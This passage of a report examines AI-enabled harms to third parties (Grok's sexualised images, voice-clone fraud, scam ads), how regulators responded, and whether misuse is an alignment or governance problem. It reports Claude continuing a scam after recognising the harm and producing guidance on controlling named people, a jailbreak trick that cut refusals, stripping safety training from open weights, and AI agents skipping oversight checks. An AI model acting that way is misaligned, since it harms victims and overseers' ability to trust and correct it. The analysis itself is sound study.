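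This works much like a negligence rule. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce it. Regulators can therefore compare companies. In the Reuters test, three competitors refused every request, so xAI would find it hard to call its own safeguards state of the art.

But the ban would not have covered most of the bikini pictures either. It applies to pictures that show exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and its preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither.

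There are two other likely gaps. The ban on using such a system applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A schoolboy who uses one at home to undress a classmate in a photo would fall under national criminal law instead. The second gap concerns open-weight models that make nudes only after someone has fine-tuned them. Whether their developers are liable may depend on whether regulators consider fine-tuning a significant technical change. Under the preamble, what a developer must do about misuse can also depend on how the model was released.

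### Cloned voices and scam advertisements

Fraud was already illegal, so newer rules mostly concern the methods that fraudsters use. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls also apply to AI-generated ones. Callers generally need consent from the person they call, who can otherwise sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A claim of that size is unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit fraud and whom the victim can't find.

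The FTC's rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses covers the scammers who posed as American law firms in False Witness, but not a man who poses as the grandmother's grandson. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update the rule, or take other action, to deal with advertising practices that may help impersonators.

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-made content must also have a mark that software can read. If the dating-app studio that used Claude had served Europeans, the rule on chatbots would have prohibited its central deception. A hidden mark might help a social network find a fake video, but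 the grandmother can't hear such a mark in a phone call.

Rules for platforms may protect more victims of fraud, because investment scams cost far more than fake family emergencies and often reach people through advertisements. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission faults Meta for failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Some used AI to show public figures apparently profiting from an investment. The Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements, which people in the EU had seen billions of times.

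Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. One remedy the Commission suggests is checking who is paying for each advertisement. That would work even if the scammer had made the video without AI, or with an open-weight model on his own computer.

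### What regulators did about Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January 2026. A block doesn't require a long investigation, but it cuts off every honest user in the country and can't protect an Indonesian woman from somebody abroad who alters her photo.

On 12 January, Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, began investigating whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it.

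In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found a fault in X's controls on children's access to pornography, which X had fixed. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not reached even provisional findings.

The case also covers only part of what Grok did. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. So Ofcom can investigate X over a picture that @Grok posts in a public thread, but not xAI for making the same picture privately in the standalone service.

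The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided in early December. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or closely connected to it.

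She also doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing law. That criticism is fair in X's case, but the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms, so they would not cover the operator of a small nudification website.

Enforcing the law against X has also become a diplomatic matter. The Commission fined the company €120 million in late 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok's pictures. X is challenging the fine in court, and the US Justice Department has applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Canada's Privacy Commissioner has already published conclusions on Grok, but he can't impose fines under the privacy law he used.

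Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users.

### Unpaid fines and open websites

Ofcom has found it much easier to impose fines than to collect them. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, reported to a parliamentary committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers by October 2026, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total.

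These fines are for all kinds of breaches of the Act, not just those involving intimate images. Most went to small services based overseas, some of which had registered in places where companies have to disclose little about themselves. Large companies usually have British assets that a court can seize, so X would find it harder not to pay. Ofcom would find it as hard to collect from the owners of many nudification websites as from the small services. At present it can't ask a court to block a site just because the owner hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider changing this. He also suggests a power to order companies to take urgent action before an investigation ends.

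On the morning the EU's ban on nudification took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One morning is too soon to judge the ban, but regulators can compare later traffic with the October figure.

Enforcing the ban will also require evidence that is hard to collect. To avoid using a real person's photo without consent, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). None rejected it because of its content, and six returned a nude version for free. But the ban protects only identifiable people, so undressing an imaginary woman doesn't break it. The article suggests letting testers lawfully use real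 photos that people have donated for testing. It also reports that the Commission is putting pressure on the companies that distribute the tools, and has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

In the United States, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the Take It Down Act's removal duty began. Prosecutors have also obtained the first sentence under the Act, against James Strahler, but it covered other crimes too, so it doesn't show what the Act alone would add.

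No study has measured whether any of these laws reduced the number of fake nudes or frauds. The nearest evidence is the 2024 test in which X acted on researchers' copyright complaints but not on their reports of non-consensual nudity. American law gave X a strong reason to act on the copyright complaints, but not on the nudity reports. This suggests that a legal duty can change how a platform treats a complaint. Repeating the test would show whether the new duty has had that effect, but not whether fewer people make the images.

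### When lawful speech comes down too

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery does serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's wording partly supports her. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an image up, but is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith because the circumstances made it look unlawful. Economists expect this kind of lopsided incentive to make platforms remove too much.

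The criminal part of the Act exempts images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal part does not. Suppose a newspaper posts a genuine photo of a politician exposing himself to a member of his staff. Publishing it might be lawful, but the politician could still demand its removal, and the platform would have 48 hours to decide. Unlike American copyright law, the Act has no specific penalty for a false request and no procedure for getting an image restored.

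A defender of the Act can reply that it covers only intimate images of the person making the request. The politician could not use it to remove an article about what he did. Wrongful removals are also easier to correct. A platform can restore a picture it wrongly removed, but a fake nude that stays up for a week may be impossible to withdraw because people will have copied it.

That is a good argument for removing images first and settling disputes afterwards, but it doesn't justify leaving out the second step. Congress could add an appeal for the person who posted the image and a penalty for knowingly false requests without slowing the removal of real abuse. The objection is therefore stronger against how Congress drafted the Act than against having a removal duty.

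Laws against tools raise a similar problem. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who edits the blog Techdirt, thinks Grok's behaviour deserves "social shunning" but considers the law far too broad and xAI's case a good one. The EU's ban is narrower. It exempts cartoons and pictures made with the subject's consent, and it requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose providers. Lawmakers argue in the preamble that these limits help justify the ban's restriction on freedom of expression, but American courts, which protect speech more strongly, might reject even a law with those limits.

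### How well a law represents the victim

Congress was responding partly to a case from October 2023, recounted by Miers, in which classmates used nudification tools on photos of two high school students. The duty to remove such images began more than two and a half years later, so it was not yet in force when Grok's users flooded X with them. The EU's ban came eleven months after the flood. A developer can change a model's behaviour in days, as xAI eventually did.

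Victims often live under a different government from the people who harm them. The men whom Date Bait targeted were Indonesian, the scammers were probably in Cambodia, and the assistant was made by OpenAI, an American company. The men can vote for Indonesia's legislators, who have little power over OpenAI beyond blocking its products, but not for the American legislators who could regulate the company.

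Many laws also depend on complaints, and a woman can't ask a platform to remove a picture she doesn't know about. But a regulator can enforce a duty on a tool's provider, such as a consent check for voice apps, before anyone has complained.

Despite these weaknesses, a law can bind every company in its jurisdiction, including those that would rather keep customers than refuse their requests. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse a request, but it can't make xAI do the same, and it can change its own rules whenever it likes. Legislatures make their rules in public, and voters can remove the people who made them.

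That authority extends to questions on which people reasonably disagree. Congress exempted matters of public concern from the criminal part of the Take It Down Act, deciding that the public's interest in an image can sometimes outweigh the objections of the person in it. The EU decided which parts of the body count as intimate, and its list doesn't include a woman's hair. In the Guardian's test, ChatGPT and Grok both removed a hijab from a woman's picture on request. Removing the hijab from a real Muslim woman's photo might humiliate her as badly as removing her clothes, but the EU's ban would not protect her from it.

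## Whether harm through a willing user is an alignment problem or a governance problem

Researchers disagree about whether harm through a willing user is a problem for alignment research or mainly one of governance, meaning the laws, liability and company policies that determine who may use a system and for what. Legislators can introduce fines for companies whose assistants help swindlers, but somebody still has to build assistants that refuse to help.

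Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) sorts the definitions into three groups. Minimal definitions require a system to follow the intentions of a particular actor, such as its user or developer. Maximal definitions require it to do what is morally good, and hazard-focused definitions require it to avoid certain dangers, such as seeking power. When the voice app reads the swindler's message to the grandmother, it is aligned with him in the minimal sense and misaligned in the maximal sense. No further facts about the app would show which sense is correct, but the choice affects who works on the problem and which methods they try.

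### Misuse as a separate problem

Christiano's definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* is minimal. People who accept it can still think fraud matters, but they will expect to prevent it by means other than alignment research.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) turn a similar division into a plan for Google DeepMind. The plan covers only harms serious enough to damage humanity, but its categories are defined for AI harms in general. Misuse means that a user deliberately has the system cause harm that its developer doesn't want. Misalignment means that the system itself knowingly causes such harm. A mistake is harm that the system didn't know it would cause. A structural risk arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

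Separating misuse from misalignment is useful in practice because the two call for different safeguards. A developer worried about malicious users can train the model to refuse them, monitor conversations and admit only vetted customers. But vetting customers does not stop a model from deceiving its developer. Guarding against that requires supervising the model more closely in training and treating it like an untrusted employee.

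Some real cases are both misuse and misalignment. The app studio that passed Claude off as thousands of people looking for a date was misusing it. But in a few conversations Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and carried on, so it also knowingly did something Anthropic didn't want. That is misalignment by the definitions of Shah and colleagues, who accept that their categories overlap.

A nudification site whose owner trained the model himself fits none of Shah and colleagues' four categories. Its users do what the developer wants, so they aren't misusing it, and the model isn't misaligned. The harm isn't a mistake, and the owner could prevent it alone, so it isn't structural. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. A company planning its own safety work has little need for a category for developers who intend harm, but the woman in the picture is harmed just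 as much whatever the developer intends.

### One principal or many

In 2020 the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger distinguished the problem of aligning one AI system with one person from the problems that arise with many people, many systems or both. Critch later argued, in an exchange with Christiano, that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what its owners want, so an extra researcher would do more good by studying how people, companies and AI systems can bargain and cooperate.

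Critch imagined a world of companies run by AI chief executives. Each board wants its AI to pause regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. But a company that pauses will fall behind its rivals, so each board tells its AI to carry on without checking. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but they fail to negotiate an agreement, and the companies end up using resources that people need to survive.

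Christiano replied that an AI is misaligned in the ordinary sense if it keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. He also doubted that commercial pressure would fix this, because many customers will be satisfied with a system that only appears to do a good job. Others in the discussion added that leaders with trustworthy AI advisers would learn of the danger in time to act.

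Better bargaining wouldn't help the grandmother, because the swindler, unlike the boards, has nothing to gain from an agreement. Christiano's side of the argument suggests giving her an assistant of her own, which could listen to the call and tell her to ring her grandson. People already check suspicious messages with ChatGPT. If such an assistant works, serving one person well protects her from somebody else's assistant. But this helps only against harms that need the victim's cooperation. It can't stop a stranger from uploading a woman's photo to a nudification site.

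Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, agrees with Critch that alignment with a single person is too narrow a goal. He warns that such alignment may embolden malicious users. It also leaves out unintended harm to third parties, as when an agent running an online shop buys goods that badly damage the environment. The law already has rules for agents with several principals, such as a trustee who must treat all the beneficiaries impartially. But those rules protect people the agent already serves, so they don't cover the grandmother.

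Shah and colleagues class most of the failures that worry Critch and Krueger as structural risks and leave them out of their plan, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create. The phone fraud isn't structural by their definition, since a single refusal by the app would have prevented it.

### Aligned for whom

LaCroix holds that alignment is always relative to a principal. He traces misalignment to three sources: objectives that are poor substitutes for what people want, people's inability to see what a system is doing, and conflicts among the people it serves or affects. He argues that institutions have to manage all three, for example through audits, liability and public consultation. He therefore sees alignment as a continuing task of governance and thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" it.

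In the phone fraud, the voice app did what its developer designed it to do, and the harm came from the conflict between two people. Information was also missing, because the app's provider couldn't see what its user was planning. LaCroix's examples emphasise a different gap, where people can't see what a system is doing.

LaCroix also predicts that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect a greater variety of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has few direct stakeholders and one narrow task, predicting the shapes of proteins. Voice apps and nudification sites also have narrow tasks, which makes them easy to align with their users but no safer for outsiders, because the task itself is harmful. LaCroix could reply that their stakeholders include everyone with a voice or a photo online, in which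 case the number of people affected matters much more than how general the system is.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, express the relative view as a number. In the simplest version, a group's misalignment on some question is the chance that two randomly chosen members, human or AI, have incompatible goals:

misalignment = conflicting pairs ÷ all pairs

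The swindler, the app and the grandmother make three pairs. The app shares the swindler's goal, so two pairs conflict and the score is 2/3. The score would be the same if the app refused him and protected her, because two pairs would still conflict. The score measures how much the group disagrees, but somebody still has to decide whose side the app should be on.

### Safety outside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people will use it. The exceptions are outputs that are objectionable in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse. A malicious user can withhold the context of use. Someone spreading disinformation, for instance, can have a model summarise news stories accurately and then add the misleading part themselves. The paper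 cites research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated intimate images made without consent as another exception. They corrected this after a reader objected, because a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. A developer can still have its model refuse to make any intimate images, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff, but hardly anyone would accept a model that refused to write emails. Their position is therefore less absolute than their title, since a refusal built into the model can work where little is lost by refusing everyone.

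Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The Reuters test of Grok supports this view, because Grok's three competitors refused given only the context the reporters supplied. However, filters around the models may have produced some of those refusals.

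Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before agents were common. An agent that phones the grandmother has far more context than a chatbot that only drafts a letter. In Squire's test, however, some models recognised a possible scam and went ahead anyway.

### When the principal means harm

Making an AI system serve its user better increases the harm if that user wants to misuse it. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. If a better voice clone raises a swindler's success rate from 2 calls in 100 to 10, for example, he defrauds five times as many people with the same number of calls. A more reliable system is also less likely to make a mistake that gives him away.

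OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it again to avoid harm. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who tried the model between the two stages, posing as a radical who wanted to slow down AI. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. That version may have served its user better than the one OpenAI released, but it was more dangerous to everyone else. Both stages used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behaviour, so in this case protecting outsiders required different instructions to the trainers rather than a new technique.

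In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine the same tradeoff in future systems more capable than people, which a single misuser might be able to use to seize power. They think a milder version of the tradeoff may apply to current AI. Alignment methods are dual-use, since a developer with bad aims can use them to make a model pursue those aims more faithfully. The paper cites the inventors of constitutional AI, a method that replaces some human feedback with an AI model's, who admit that their work also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

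They also point out that better alignment doesn't have to increase misuse. If a system's goals reflect the interests of everyone who matters morally, they leave out no third party's interests. That works for the phone fraud, because a system that gave the grandmother's interests proper weight would refuse to help the swindler. But a system that gave weight to both a reporter and the surgeon she is exposing would still have to choose between their interests.

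### If the developer forbids it

OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to help scammers, so if OpenAI is ChatGPT's principal, ChatGPT disobeys its principal when it writes a scam letter. Guest and colleagues conclude that the bad principal problem doesn't arise in such cases, because closer alignment with the developer makes misuse less likely. This is the strongest reply to the claim that the hard part of alignment concerns third parties, since it implies that most harm to them is another failure to do what one party, the developer, wants.

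Treating this harm as an alignment problem explains failed refusals well. In the AgentHarm test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far fewer malicious tasks once the researchers used a standard trick for getting round safeguards, though Anthropic's wishes hadn't changed. One likely cause, described by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, is that companies train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and users write prompts that set these aims against each other. A model that followed its developer more reliably would protect more people, and alignment researchers are the obvious people to build it.

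The reply explains much less when the model obeys its developer and somebody still gets hurt. A model that describes shoplifting methods to a thief posing as a shopkeeper does what both the thief and OpenAI want. People can also get hurt when the developer has forbidden the harm. The model in the voice app could be trying its best to obey a ban on fraud, which is all that Christiano's definition requires, and still read out the swindler's message.

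Even if a model is perfectly obedient, its developer still has to choose the rules it follows. Two developers could both have perfectly obedient models, and one model could help the reporter write about the surgeon's drinking while the other declines. Calling both models aligned doesn't help either developer decide which rule to choose.

Outsiders also have no assurance that a developer will choose a rule that protects them. If the owner of a nudification site is the principal, a more obedient model is worse for the women in the photos, which is the bad principal problem again. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also make himself its principal. Guest and colleagues report that by 2023, someone with a language model's weights could remove most of its safety training with an ordinary computer and only hundreds of dollars. They recommend keeping malicious actors away from the computing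 power needed to train powerful models and considering limits on publishing the most powerful ones. Both are measures for governments and companies rather than changes to a model's behaviour.

### From common to hard

Even a large number of victims wouldn't show that harm to outsiders is the characteristic failure of AI assistants. In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles a billion requests a week. It helps with a fraud in one of every 100,000 requests, costing someone $2,000 each time, and makes an error in one of every 1,000, costing the user $10. That makes 10,000 frauds and a million errors a week. Fraud accounts for about 1% of the harmful incidents and two-thirds of the losses, but only 0.001% of requests. Which figure matters depends on whether the aim is to reduce losses, reduce incidents or describe how assistants usually behave.

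How often a harm occurs is an even worse guide to how hard it is to prevent. Grok's sexualised pictures are among the most numerous harms in the evidence, yet xAI could have prevented most of them by refusing blunt requests, as its competitors did. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only once, but that doesn't mean such agents are easy to control. A harm may also be rare because companies spend heavily on preventing it. All these counts come from current systems, whose failures may not predict those of far more capable ones.

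### What makes prevention hard

Prevention can be hard for technical, informational, commercial or political reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Claude refused a user's first request but then wrote guidance on controlling ten named Chinese citizens. This is a technical failure, since neither more information about the user nor a stricter law would have made Claude consistent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and infer that preventing misuse is very hard, because no AI company has managed it despite extensive efforts. That inference is fair for determined users, who can keep trying new prompts, but less convincing for the many people who give up or ask for something else after a refusal.

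A model asked to write a phishing email may lack the information it would need to recognize the request as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. However well it was trained, a model could not refuse to write every such email without also refusing ordinary office work. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links are better defenses because they can be used to check what the recipient is about to open. A provider that later reviews the user's account may also be able to match the requests to a known attack.

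Voice apps without a consent check illustrate the commercial difficulty, since the companies would have paid for a check that mostly benefits other people. Guest and colleagues describe a related trap, which they call the dangerous valley. Making a product somewhat safer can leave society worse off if it makes the product just safe enough for the developer to release. They have large-scale accidents and misuse in mind, but the reasoning also works for fraud. Suppose a voice app earns its developer $1 million a year before compensation and is worth another $1 million to honest customers. The developer has to compensate victims for a tenth of their losses. (These figures are invented too, and the last column leaves out the swindlers' gains.)

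| Safeguards | Fraud losses if released | Developer's profit | Effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $50 million | −$4 million | −$48 million |
| Moderate | $5 million | +$0.5 million | −$3 million |
| Strong | $0.5 million | +$0.95 million | +$1.5 million |

The developer keeps the app off the market if its safeguards are weak, so nobody loses anything. If they are moderate, it releases the app, and society is $3 million worse off. Strong safeguards would then be worth $4.5 million to society but only $450,000 to the developer, so it won't add them if they cost more than that. Alignment research could make the safeguards cheaper. Making the developer pay for more of the losses, or requiring a licence before release, would address the developer's incentive directly.

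When ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab from a woman's picture, the difficulty was political. People disagree about whether a company should treat a woman's hair as private when she does, and about who has the authority to decide. None of the difficulties above explains the case, because the request was clear, both systems could have refused, and refusing would have cost the companies very little. LaCroix discusses the proposal that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing the rules. He thinks this could reduce conflict over authority, but doubts that any real procedure would be completely fair, since some people always have more power, expertise and information than others. The women whose pictures strangers might alter are seldom among the people with the most influence over an AI company's rules.
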